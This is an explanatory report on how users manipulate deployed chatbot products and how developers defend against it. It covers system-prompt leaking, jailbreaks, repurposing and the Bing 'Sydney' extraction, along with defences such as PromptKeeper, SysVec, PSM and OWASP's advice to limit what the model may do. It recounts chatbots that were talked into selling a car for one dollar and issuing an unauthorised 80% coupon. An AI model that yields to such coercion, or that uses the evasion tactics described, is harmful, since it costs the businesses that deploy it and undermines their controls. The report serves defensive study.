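# Resilience and context-awareness as defences against users who manipulate generative AI products

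## How a deployed AI product is put together and how users manipulate it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Companies use these models to build products such as shopping assistants, customer-service chatbots, travel planners and coding tools. Few of these companies train their own model. A developer, meaning whoever builds and offers the product, usually pays a model provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access to a general-purpose model and gives it a narrow job by writing instructions in ordinary language. The user never sees these instructions. Sometimes one company is both developer and model provider, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

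Most users use the product as it is. Some try to extract its hidden instructions or make it do things its developer did not intend, and usually they need only the chat window. Developers and security specialists disagree about how to respond to these users, and much of the disagreement stems from how these products work internally.

### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a customer viewing a tent on an outdoor shop's website asks the shop's assistant for something lighter under £200. Before the model receives the question, the shop's software adds a good deal of other text around it.

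The system prompt contains the developer's hidden instructions, which the software places before the user's message each time it calls the model. In *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, Shazal and Koen (2026) advise Anthropic's business customers to include rules for carts and checkout, rules for presenting products, safety and legal rules, brand constraints, and key facts about the customer, such as an allergy. Procedures that few conversations need go into separate files, which the model loads on demand.

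The system prompt is accompanied by descriptions of tools, which are programs the model can use, for instance to search the catalogue or change the cart. The model cannot run a tool itself, so it writes a request in a fixed format and the shop's software carries it out. The software also supplies the earlier conversation and the details of the tent on the customer's screen. The customer's question comes near the end of the input.

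The model's first output is probably a request to search for tents under £200. The shop's existing search engine finds and ranks the tents, and the software adds the results to the text and calls the model again. The model then chooses which tents to recommend. In the design that Shazal and Koen favour, the display is also a tool call. The model lists the products to show, the shop's server validates the list and fills in the details, and the customer's browser draws the page. The customer sees three tents and a sentence or two. The hidden context is everything else that the model could read and the customer could not (system prompt, tool descriptions, retrieved documents, workflow rules).

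Checks can sit at several points along this path. A guardrail is a check outside the main model that inspects inputs or outputs and can block them. The UK government's guidance page *AI Insights* recommends that systems examine and clean every response before returning it. NVIDIA's *Retail Shopping Assistant*, a reference design that other companies can copy, includes an optional guardrail to keep conversations on topic. Its catalogue search uses no generative model, and ordinary code adds up the cart. The price of a tent therefore comes from a database, and customers can't change the stored price by talking to the assistant. But the topics the assistant will discuss and what it tells the customer about the price depend on the model.

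### One stream of text

By the time the model works on the question, the software has joined all these pieces into a single text. OpenAI publishes a worked example in the documentation for its gpt-oss models. A developer's instruction about tone, descriptions of some weather functions, a user's question about San Francisco, the model's own call to a function and the temperature that came back all follow one another in one run of text, and the model continues from where it ends. Markers divide the messages, and each message carries a label for its role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. (OpenAI reserves "system" for the model provider's own settings. Its "developer" message is what most of the industry calls the system prompt.)

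The application sets these labels, according to the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). A user therefore cannot normally give a message the developer's rank. OpenAI trained its models on the labelled format and on an order of precedence in which the developer outranks the user. The models have learned to follow that order most of the time, but nothing in their design forces them to. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models infer who is speaking more from the style of a passage than from its label.

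*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares language models with databases, which programs query in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can type SQL and the database will run it. This flaw caused breaches for years, but parameterised queries fix it. The programmer sends the query and the visitor's text separately, and the database engine never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next fragment of a sequence of text. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark the data for it, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

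David C concludes that developers may never be able to rule out this kind of manipulation the way they can rule out SQL injection, and should work on making it less likely and less harmful. The argument is about architecture, so it explains why nobody can offer a guarantee, but not how rarely a well-trained model might fail in practice.

### What manipulating users are after

Four aims recur. They differ in whose rules the user breaks and in who pays.

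Prompt leaking means getting a product to reveal its system prompt, word for word or in substance. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, liken the system prompt to the core logic of a conventional program, with the model as the engine that runs it. They extracted prompts from most of the 1,200 applications they tested and sorted what came out. Every leaked prompt contained task rules from which a stranger could reconstruct or clone the product. Some exposed more:

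- details of internal workflows, such as the names and inputs of tools (5.1%);
- content from private documents attached to the application (4.7%);
- personal details of the developer, in some cases a home address (2.9%);
- access secrets such as the keys to paid services (1.6%).

The developer of one popular travel planner had put the key to a mapping service in the prompt, so anyone who obtained the prompt could use the service on the developer's account. The harm from a leak therefore depends on what the developer includes in the prompt.

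Other users want the product to offer or do something its developer has forbidden. In late 2023 a visitor got the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree to sell a $76,000 car for one dollar, according to Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post for a Syracuse University law journal, recounts a case from a small British business. The only evidence for it is an anonymous Reddit post of February 2026, so the details deserve some caution. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the business's chatbot to grant a discount and then to keep raising it. At 80% the chatbot produced a coupon code, which it had no authority to issue. The shop's order system did not accept the code, so the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, paid a deposit and put the code in the comments. The owner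 refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. If the chatbot had been able to change prices itself, the discount would have gone through. David C advises developers to assume that if a model can call tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them.

A jailbreak is a message or conversation that gets a model to produce what its safety training is meant to prevent. The model provider sets the rules that a jailbreak breaks. OpenAI's Model Spec includes some that neither developers nor users can override, such as the bans on helping to create biological weapons or material that depicts child abuse. The harm falls mainly on people outside the conversation, although the developer's name is on the product. A shop's assistant is as exposed to jailbreaks as any other chatbot, because the shop's instructions are added to a general-purpose model that was trained on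 far more than information about the shop's products.

In repurposing, the mildest of the four, people use a narrow product as a free general-purpose model to write code or do homework, and the developer pays for the computing. In extreme cases, someone uses so much of the model's capacity that the service is no longer viable, an attack that the UK government's guidance lists as "denial of wallet". It is hard to tell how common repurposing is, because the best-known stories seem to be fake. In spring 2026, posts about a McDonald's assistant that debugged Python programs drew about 1.6 million views, but a source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence that this had happened. Chipotle's spokeswoman said that the image in a nearly identical story had been doctored and that the company's bot did not use generative AI. Fast Company also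 reports real cases, chiefly at Amazon, whose shopping assistant Rufus answered questions unrelated to shopping.

Achieving one of these aims can help a user achieve another. A few of the prompts that Yang and colleagues recovered contained the rules the model was supposed to use to recognise and refuse attacks, and those rules could help someone plan another attack.

### Direct and indirect injection

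Much of the security literature calls these practices prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022 and is used loosely. The UK government's guidance, for example, counts prompt leaking as a form of prompt injection but treats jailbreaking separately. The distinction between direct and indirect injection is clearer. In direct prompt injection, a user writes a message to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the product processes. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains invisible instructions to approve the candidate. The candidate never uses the recruiter's system, and the recruiter is both the user and the victim.

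This report covers the direct kind, in which the user does the manipulating. In one respect it is harder to defend against than the indirect kind. Under the Model Spec, text from a tool or a quoted document has no authority by default, so a model can disregard any command in it. A user's message does have authority, and an assistant that ignored its users' instructions would be useless. The model therefore has to tell acceptable instructions from unacceptable ones when both come from the same person through the same input box.

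### The Bing Chat disclosure

A case in February 2023 made the problem widely known. Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine on a Tuesday. By Wednesday, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack [Updated]* (2023), Stanford student Kevin Liu had used a direct injection to obtain its initial instructions, which included its code name, Sydney, and an order not to disclose it. A model can make up plausible instructions, so Liu's list was weak evidence until another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list by a different method on Thursday. A Microsoft spokeswoman confirmed the following week that the list was genuine.

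Willison (2023), a blogger who follows AI security, reproduced some of the lines. In one, the chatbot's makers instructed it to decline any request for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". This line, which leaked with the rest, is an early example of a defensive instruction, a sentence in the system prompt telling the model not to reveal or abandon its instructions. By Friday Liu's original message no longer worked, but Liu got the instructions again with another method.

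The rules that Ars Technica quoted were mild, covering how the chatbot should introduce itself, what tone to take and which jokes to decline. The leak embarrassed Microsoft somewhat, but any other harm to the company is harder to identify, and people still disagree about how much such leaks matter.

### Who does this, and what a defence has to achieve

Some users, such as Liu and von Hagen, are curious about how a product works. Competitors have a commercial reason to want a prompt that took months to refine. Others want free use of an expensive model or help with something harmful, and researchers such as Yang and colleagues probe products so they can report weaknesses to the companies responsible. Their messages can look alike, and some questions about a product's rules are innocent, as when a customer asks about a shop's returns policy. A product cannot reliably identify who is typing.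 According to the Model Spec, a model that a developer reaches through OpenAI's programming interface cannot even detect whether there is a user separate from the developer.

Resilience is a product's ability to withstand manipulation and to limit the harm when an attempt succeeds. The British shop's chatbot failed to withstand manipulation, but its order system limited the harm rather well. Context-awareness means considering the product's purpose, the source of each instruction and the earlier conversation when deciding how to answer. A request to debug a program is normal in a coding tool but out of place in a burger chain's help window. A user who asks once for a better price is haggling, but one who keeps asking for an hour and builds on each concession is manipulating the product, which is clear only from the whole conversation.

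There are five competing views on how developers should defend against manipulation. People who regard the system prompt as a business asset want developers to keep it secret and use technical means to stop it leaking. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks, takes the opposite position: developers should write the prompt as if everyone could read it and enforce the rules that matter in ordinary software. Some model providers train the model to rank instructions by their source, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the "chain of command". A fourth view is that the model should judge each request in context, considering what the product is for and where the conversation has been heading. The fifth is that users who manipulate the product should face legal action, through terms of use, trade-secret claims and computer-misuse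 statutes.

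## The view that the hidden prompt should be kept secret

People who want developers to keep the system prompt secret start from its commercial value. Two companies can rent the same model from the same provider at the same price. If one company's assistant is much better, the difference probably lies in what each company has added, and much of that is in the system prompt. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) argues that the prompt often gives a company more of an advantage than the model does, because the model is widely available. *PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) calls the prompt the "secret sauce" that separates a specialised product from a generic one.

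The contents of system prompts give this view some support. *Configuration, Not Conscience*, a 2026 study of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, found that operational instructions take up most of the text, far more than statements about values or refusals. A system prompt is therefore closer to a product's operating manual than to a list of forbidden topics. A developer may spend months revising it and testing how the model responds. Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, write that companies "invest considerable resources" in good prompts and often regard them as intellectual property.

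Rivals can use a leaked prompt to clone the product, and Jawad and Brunel point out that people already sell prompts on marketplaces, which gives others a reason to steal them. A leak can also help attackers. Yang and colleagues cite a reported flaw in Windsurf, a coding assistant, that let attackers use what the prompt revealed about a web-reading tool to steal sensitive configuration files. The tool was poorly protected, so secrecy would have hidden the weakness without removing it, but attackers who have to guess which tools exist need more time and are easier to detect.

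Developers also have a legal reason to try to keep the prompt secret. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a developer who makes no attempt may have no trade secret rights to enforce later.

Many developers assume their prompts are already private. Yang and colleagues wrote to 368 developers about leaks, and many of those who replied were surprised that users could extract the prompt. Two of the platforms involved, Alibaba and Baidu, classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid rewards for the reports.

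### Why a prompt is hard to hide

A model has to read the hidden prompt to follow it, and a model that can read a text can usually repeat it. *You Can’t Steal Nothing* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that providers can't simply train this ability away, because models need it to summarise a document or pick out its key sentences. Providers can only train the model to refuse when it recognises an attempt to extract the prompt.

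A model reveals some of its prompt even if it never quotes it, because its ordinary answers reflect its instructions. Researchers have built software that reconstructs a prompt from a collection of such answers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a prompt is perfectly private only if the model never receives it, in which case the prompt has no effect.

Methods for protecting a prompt differ in how much access to the model they need. Developers who rent a model send text and get text back, sometimes with a few probabilities. They can't inspect or change the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The model provider can do both, as can a developer who runs a copy of an open model.

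### Adding words to the prompt

The simplest method is a defensive instruction, which tells the model not to reveal its prompt. About 52% of the applications whose prompts Yang and colleagues extracted already had one. Developers can also repeat the warning at the end of the prompt, include an example of an attack to help the model recognise others, or put marks around the user's message to separate it from the instructions.

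Other defences try to mislead the attacker or the model. A developer can plant a decoy prompt, a harmless and easily extracted instruction, in the hope that an attacker will mistake it for the real one. Some developers scatter rare or irrelevant words around the prompt to disrupt automated attacks, or put a long run of meaningless text in front of it to draw the model's attention elsewhere. Developers can also forbid the model to quote more than, say, 20 words at a time.

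Anyone who can write a system prompt can add a warning to it, and the product otherwise works as before. But the warning has to compete with the user's message. As Jawad and Brunel put it, a request for the prompt is just another instruction to a model trained to be helpful. They also cite earlier research in which marking off the instructions with tags made leaks more common.

### Checking replies and questions

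A developer can check each reply for the hidden prompt before the user sees it, rather than relying on the model not to reveal it. The obvious check is to block any reply that shares a run of words with the prompt. An attacker can get round this by having the model paraphrase or translate the prompt. A more flexible check converts the reply and the prompt into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how close the lists are. How well this works depends on the conversion software. Jiang and colleagues tried a converter trained mainly on English, which could miss an English prompt translated into French.

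Their own method, PromptKeeper, uses the model's token probabilities instead of comparing the texts. When a model writes, it gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. PromptKeeper averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in the reply. The result, M, measures how predictable the reply was, given the prompt and the question.

Before launch, the developer collects values of M for two sets of replies. The model writes one set with the secret prompt in place and the other without it, in answer to questions unrelated to the prompt. Each set gives a curve showing how common each value of M is. For a live reply, PromptKeeper reads off the height of both curves at that reply's M and divides one by the other:

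Λ = g_with(M) / g_without(M)

A high Λ means the reply looks like those written with the prompt. The test treats the reply as a leak unless Λ falls below a cut-off. The developer sets the cut-off by choosing α, the accepted rate of wrongly clearing leaking replies. Jiang and colleagues usually set α at 5%. With a higher α, more of the original replies pass, so the product follows its instructions more closely but protects them less.

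Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this is awkward. Any reply that follows the prompt depends on it, so strictly, every useful reply leaks. Zero leakage is only a baseline for measurement, and α sets how much dependence the developer will tolerate.

Refusing to answer when a reply fails the test would leak information about the prompt. In one demonstration, an email-writing assistant's prompt set a limit of 100 words, and the pattern of blocked replies revealed the number. PromptKeeper therefore has the model answer again with a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions, so the user gets a normal-looking answer and can't tell that anything was blocked.

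PromptKeeper needs the probability of every token in the reply. Many commercial interfaces withhold these probabilities, so Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper only on open models. The method also works best with a fixed prompt. If the prompt changes with each request, as when a shop inserts facts about the customer, the developer has to re-estimate the curves or prepare them in advance for a limited set of templates.

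A developer who can't get these probabilities can monitor users' messages instead. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, which sits between the user and the model. A small classifier first blocks messages that are plainly attempts to extract the prompt. AdvGuard then links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. If a cluster of unusually similar messages builds up, a second classifier judges from the pattern of links whether they look like an attack or like someone innocently rewording a question.

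AdvGuard needs no access to the model, the prompt or the replies, so it suits a developer who rents a model. But it can't detect whether any of the prompt has leaked, and it wasn't designed to catch an attacker who spreads the questions over several accounts.

### Replacing the text with numbers

Some researchers would rather make sure that there is nothing readable to steal. Before a model processes a token, it looks the token up in a table and replaces it with a long list of numbers called an embedding. A soft prompt is a series of such lists that comes from training instead of from the table. Since the numbers can take any value, they generally match no entry in the table, and there is no reliable way to turn them back into words. (Researchers call an ordinary text prompt a hard prompt.)

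Pape and colleagues use this property in a method that later papers call PromptObfuscation. They start with random numbers and adjust them until the model behaves as it did with the original prompt. If s is the original, s′ the replacement and U a set of sample questions, the aim is to find the s′ that minimises

Σ ℓ(s, s′, u), summed over every question u in U

Here ℓ measures how much the model's output with s′ differs from its output with s. One part of ℓ penalises wrong tokens, and the other penalises differences in the probabilities the model gives to all possible tokens. Pape and colleagues used 640 sample questions from each dataset for the adjustment and kept 160 for testing.

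The first attempt used hard prompts, which are strings of ordinary tokens chosen to have the same effect as the original prompt. These looked like gibberish but still revealed the original instructions. For example, the replacement for an instruction to talk like a pirate still contained the word "pirate". Soft prompts avoid this problem. Most of the prompts in these experiments were only about ten tokens long, but the method also worked in a case study with a longer prompt from a real application.

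The developer needs the model's weights to make either version of the prompt, hard or soft. The developer can then enter a finished hard prompt into a rented model as ordinary text, but a soft prompt has to go in through the embedding layer, which rented models don't normally expose.

System Vectors (SysVec), a method from Cao and colleagues, removes the hidden prompt from the model's input. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes its results to the next as lists of numbers. In place of the prompt, SysVec adds one learned vector, v, at a layer near the middle. If that layer would normally pass on h, the next layer receives h + kv, where k sets the vector's strength. A user who gets the model to repeat its whole input therefore won't find the instructions there.

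To train the vector, Cao and colleagues had the model answer each of 800 questions twice, with the written prompt (y₁) and without it (y₀). Training then minimises the average of

−log σ( β log[p_v(y₁)/p(y₁)] − β log[p_v(y₀)/p(y₀)] )

where p is the probability of an answer from the unmodified model, p_v is its probability once the vector is added, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. In words, the vector should make the answers that followed the prompt more likely and the answers that ignored it less likely.

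Training took about 27 minutes on one high-end chip. After that, each request takes less computation because the model no longer has to process a long prompt. But every change to the vector requires more training, although starting from the old vector cut the time by about 46% in one test. Developers can add urgent changes as ordinary text, but that text can leak. Details that vary from customer to customer also have to go in as text, because training a vector for each customer would be impractical.

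SysVec requires access to the model's internals, so Cao and colleagues suggest that providers could offer it as a service. The developer would submit a written prompt, and the provider would train and install the vector. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) gives some independent support for the general approach. It reports that models under attack sometimes repeated the system prompts meant to protect them, and it recommends intervening inside the model when the prompt needs protection.

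Keeping a prompt's wording secret doesn't fully prevent attackers from copying its effects. Cao and colleagues also tested an attack using a copy of the same model, knowledge of the defence and the output probabilities for 5,000 requests. They couldn't recover a usable written prompt, but they trained their own vector that reproduced much of the product's behaviour. They note that this kind of copying could in theory defeat any defence, as long as the product follows its prompt well. This is a serious limitation for a developer who is mainly worried about clones, although few attackers would have so much access.

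### Searching for protective wording

Prompt Sensitivity Minimization (PSM), from Jawad and Brunel, is meant for developers who rent. It goes back to adding words to the prompt, but has a computer search for the best ones. If P is the original prompt, S is the added text (the "shield") and ⊕ means joining the two, the problem is to

minimise L(P ⊕ S) over S, subject to U(P ⊕ S) ≥ τ

L is the amount that leaks, U is how useful the product remains, and τ is the lowest acceptable usefulness. PSM searches for the shield that allows the least leakage while keeping usefulness at or above τ.

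To measure L, Jawad and Brunel send the model 50 extraction requests. For each reply, they find the longest series of words that also occurs in the prompt in the same order, and divide its length by that of the prompt. L is a smoothed maximum of the 50 results, so it mostly reflects the worst leak. To measure U, they compare replies to ordinary questions with reference answers and check how much the shield reduces the similarity. They suggest a τ of 0.9, which allows a reduction of about a tenth.

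A second language model searches for the shield by writing five candidates, which the software scores. The software then gives the model the best shields so far with their scores, and the model writes five more. The shield goes at the end of the prompt because models tend to give later instructions more weight. The search needs only ordinary access to the two models, and once it is over the developer pays only for a slightly longer prompt. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) tried a simpler method. They had a reasoning model rewrite the system prompt once, and found that even small changes in wording and structure could reduce leaks considerably.

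PSM's results depend on how well it measures leakage. Jawad and Brunel give an L below 0.65 as an example of when to stop searching. By their formula, a shield could pass even if one of the 50 requests recovered 60% of the prompt, as long as the other 49 recovered nothing. L also counts matching words, so a translated prompt would score as a small leak. Developers can add their own requests, but the search can only guard against attacks that someone has thought to include.

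## The view that the hidden prompt should be treated as public

PromptKeeper, SysVec and PSM are designed to stop the prompt from leaking, whereas OWASP assumes that users will eventually obtain it. In the 2025 edition of its list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models, OWASP tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. If developers follow this advice, the whole prompt can leak without compromising any passwords or access rules.

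OWASP's reason is partly practical, since a product's ordinary answers reveal many of its restrictions. If a shop's assistant refuses questions about three topics out of ten, the user already knows much of the rule.

OWASP also places the fault in the developer's design rather than in the leak. Hiding the prompt better would not correct the mistake of putting a database password in it, or of listing there who may edit customer records and letting a language model decide who has permission.

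### OWASP's four measures

The first measure is to keep sensitive data out of the prompt. OWASP counts passwords, the keys to paid services, the names of databases and the structure of user roles as sensitive, and recommends moving them to systems that the model can't access directly. The travel planner's prompt, for example, held the key to a mapping service. If the planner's own server held the key instead, the model would write only the name of the place to show on the map, and the server would add the key and contact the mapping service. No conversation could then reveal the key, because the model would never have received it.

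Developers should also avoid relying on the prompt to strictly control the model's behaviour, since a user may be able to override it. An instruction to sound cheerful can reasonably stay there, because little harm follows if the model ignores it.

Third, OWASP recommends guardrails that inspect the output independently, and prefers them to relying on the model's training or on instructions in the prompt.

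The last and strictest measure bars developers from leaving decisions about permissions to the model, whether through the prompt or in any other way. OWASP wants these decisions to be deterministic and auditable, and language models are poor at both. A deterministic system always gives the same answer to the same request from the same account, however the user words it. If the system is also auditable, somebody can later read the rule and the records to see why it allowed a request.

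In one of OWASP's scenarios, the prompt contains instructions against offensive content, external links and running code. An attacker reads the prompt, overrides it with an injection and runs code on the company's machine. If the product had been unable to run code, overriding the instruction against it would have achieved nothing.

### A daily limit in two designs

OWASP also mentions a bank chatbot whose prompt contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day and a maximum loan of $10,000. How much a user can gain by manipulating the chatbot depends on what the rest of the bank's software does.

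Suppose first that the limit exists only in the prompt. The assistant has a tool for sending money, and the payment server carries out any request as long as the account holds enough money. Only the model compares the amount with $5,000. A user who extracts the prompt learns both figures and, more usefully, that the limit is just an instruction to the model. If the user then persuades the model that the limit doesn't apply, the model requests a payment of $20,000 and the server sends it. The user doesn't need to extract the prompt to learn of the limit, since the assistant will probably mention it the first time it refuses a payment. The user may also be a thief who has got into someone else's account, which is one of the situations a daily limit is meant to protect against.

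This design can fail without any manipulation. A customer might send $3,000 in the morning and another $3,000 in a new conversation in the afternoon. Unless the software supplies the day's total, the model checks each payment separately and finds it under the limit.

In the second design, the payment server enforces the limit. The model still writes the request, with a payee and an amount. The server identifies the customer from the login, looks up what the account has already sent that day, and makes the payment only if

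sent today + amount requested ≤ $5,000

If the customer has sent $3,200 and asks to send $2,500 more, the total would be $5,700, which exceeds the limit, so the server refuses and returns an error. The customer may persuade the model to say that the limit no longer exists, but the server will still check the total and refuse the transfer. The customer also gains nothing by reading the prompt, because the bank would tell any customer the limit. The prompt can still mention the limit so that the assistant can explain it.

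The server takes the customer's identity from the login. If it accepted an account number from the model instead, a user could get the model to supply someone else's, and the server would check the wrong person's limit.

The second design doesn't stop the assistant from making false statements. A manipulated model could still tell a customer that a payment has gone through or that the bank will waive a fee. The bank can prevent the first by having ordinary code display the payment's status from the server's records. Promises about fees are harder to prevent because they can appear anywhere in a conversation.

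### From system prompt to hidden context

In August 2026 OWASP published a new edition of the list, which renamed "System Prompt Leakage" to "Hidden Context Exposure". According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), the new category covers extracting, inferring or reconstructing any part of the hidden context, not only the system prompt. Under the old title, a developer could remove secrets from the system prompt but overlook a password in a tool description.

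The advice itself has changed little. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the new edition's advice to design "under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with OWASP, reports that hidden context should not be the sole control for authorisation or policy enforcement. The word "sole" implies that the prompt may still contain a rule if something else also enforces it.

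OWASP now treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, and rates its severity from informational to critical depending on what leaks. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's guide, gives examples from the middle of that range. In one, a support chatbot's prompt contains the code for premium customers and the name of the agent that serves them. Someone who reads it can pose as a premium customer, but this works only if the product doesn't check the claim. In another, an attacker obtains descriptions of the chatbot's tools, which contain no password but reveal which tools exist and what inputs they accept.

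SecureFlag recommends giving the model only the tools that each task needs and keeping hints about roles and permissions out of the tool descriptions. Developers can't remove much more than that, because a model needs a reasonably full description of a tool to use it properly.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

The new edition also gives broader advice, which Invicti quotes: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." OWASP wants developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre had reached much the same conclusion eight months earlier.

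David C suggests treating prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem. In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no known fix removes the confusion. Designers should therefore concentrate on using ordinary software to restrict what the model can do, in David C's view. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for it. This last point goes further than OWASP's four measures, which cover only how to build a product safely.

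David C also cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. David C's example is a model that reads emails from strangers, but the rule applies equally well to users who try to manipulate a model. Under this rule, a bank's assistant answering a customer could do only what the customer could already do on the bank's website, so fooling it would give the customer no extra power over any account.

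The rule doesn't suit every product. Some companies want an assistant to grant things that customers can't take for themselves, such as a goodwill refund. The assistant then has to use the company's authority, and the developer needs other ways to limit the damage.

The principle of least privilege is that each part of a system should have only the access its job requires. OWASP lists the opposite, "excessive agency", as a separate risk and moved it from sixth place to third in 2026. Respan's examples are a tool that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send mail, and a record-lookup tool whose database login also lets it delete records. The remedy is to keep credentials in ordinary code and have a separate program recheck each sensitive request just before carrying it out.

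If tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends a different agent for each level. A bank could have one agent for general questions, with no access to accounts, and another that handles payments after the customer logs in. A user who takes control of the first agent then can't move money, as long as the payment system checks the login itself. Otherwise, the first agent could falsely claim that the customer is entitled to pay.

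Many products ask someone to approve an action that is hard to reverse. Asking the user to confirm helps against honest mistakes and indirect injection, but it is useless when the user is the one manipulating the product, because they will agree. In that case, the company's staff or a fixed rule has to approve the action. The owner of the British shop in effect performed this check by cancelling the discounted order.

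A company that lets its assistant grant refunds can cap them at, for example, £20 per order and £100 per customer each month. This limits the loss from any one account, however persuasive the customer is. The same approach works for computing costs. Respan points out that limiting the number of requests doesn't prevent a denial-of-wallet attack if each request can be expensive, so developers also need a hard ceiling on spending. A ceiling for each user also limits the cost of repurposing, without requiring the product to recognise homework questions.

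Few of these ideas are new. The security company Mend.io, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, notes that security teams have used least privilege, spending limits and human approval for twenty years. Mend.io thinks large companies will find it harder to identify which AI components they have and what each can reach. OWASP is also moving from advice towards enforcement. In September 2026 it announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies apply controls while an agent is running.

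Controls outside the model also make manipulation easier to notice. David C expects attackers to need several attempts and recommends logging failed tool calls to catch them early. In the second bank design, a series of refused $20,000 payments would be a clear warning, whereas the bank's logs in the first design might show only a successful payment.

### Companies that publish their prompts

A few model providers not only assume that users can discover their prompts but also publish them online. Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* reports that the head of developer relations, Alex Albert, promised regular updates but gave no reason for the policy. By September 2026, the archive included past and current versions but not the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork,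 according to *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026).

Even for the chat apps, Anthropic has held some text back. In May 2025 it left out Claude's tool instructions, which then leaked, as Willison (2025) recounts in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide", and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok’s “White Genocide” Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification* reports that the company promised to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could review and comment on every change. The aim was to regain trust, whereas OWASP's argument concerns security and would apply even if nobody outside the company wanted to read the prompt.

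Few AI companies publish their system prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that xAI regularly published its prompts under a licence that allows reuse. It found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta for their most advanced systems. In April 2026 Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, described Anthropic as the only major lab that published the prompts for its chat products. This conflicts with the institute's finding on xAI, unless xAI had stopped publishing by then.

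### Rules that ordinary code cannot enforce

The bank's limit is an easy case for OWASP because a computer can check it with one addition and one comparison. Many rules in real prompts can't be checked so simply. *Anthropic Release Notes* (Willison, 2024) quotes several from an early Claude prompt. One requires the model to offer "careful thoughts and clear information" on controversial topics. Another forbids unnecessary affirmations, and in particular beginning a reply with "Certainly". A line of code could catch the word "Certainly", but whether some other polite phrase is unnecessary depends on the conversation.

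These rules can make up a large part of a product. In *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, Copes read all 29 versions then available and found that the prompts had grown from a few basic facts to thousands of words, including safety rules and writing advice. A developer who moved every rule that ordinary software can enforce out of the prompt would still have a long prompt, and the product's character would still depend on the model following it.

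This may not matter much for a rule about tone, but it matters more for judgements about harm. A question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix could come from a worried parent or from someone who wants to hurt people, and no formula separates the two. OWASP recommends that developers detect harmful content with systems outside the main model. Such a system is often another trained model, which can make mistakes and which users can also try to fool. Making users get past two models instead of one is an improvement, but it doesn't give the developer the certainty that the payment server provides.

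Secrecy may therefore have some value for the rules that remain. Meiri, a researcher at the security company Akamai, describes in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (2026) how attackers first map a product by asking what it can do, which tools it has and what it will refuse. Each question looks harmless, but together the answers help the attacker plan a more precise attack. Meiri says this matches research on more than 170 real assistants. Akamai sells software to detect such probing, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but OWASP also accepts that leaked rules can help attackers target an injection better.

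OWASP's advice also does little for a developer worried about imitators, because its 2025 entry on prompt leakage deals with security and doesn't mention competitors. Published prompts have helped other people write their own. PromptLayer's *What we can learn from Anthropic's System prompt updates* (2025) draws lessons for developers from more than 15 versions of Claude's prompt.

Anthropic's openness about Claude's prompt is weak evidence that other companies could safely be as open. Someone who copies Claude's prompt still needs access to Claude to reproduce the product, and Anthropic controls that access. A developer who rents a model from Anthropic has no such protection, because a rival can rent the same one.

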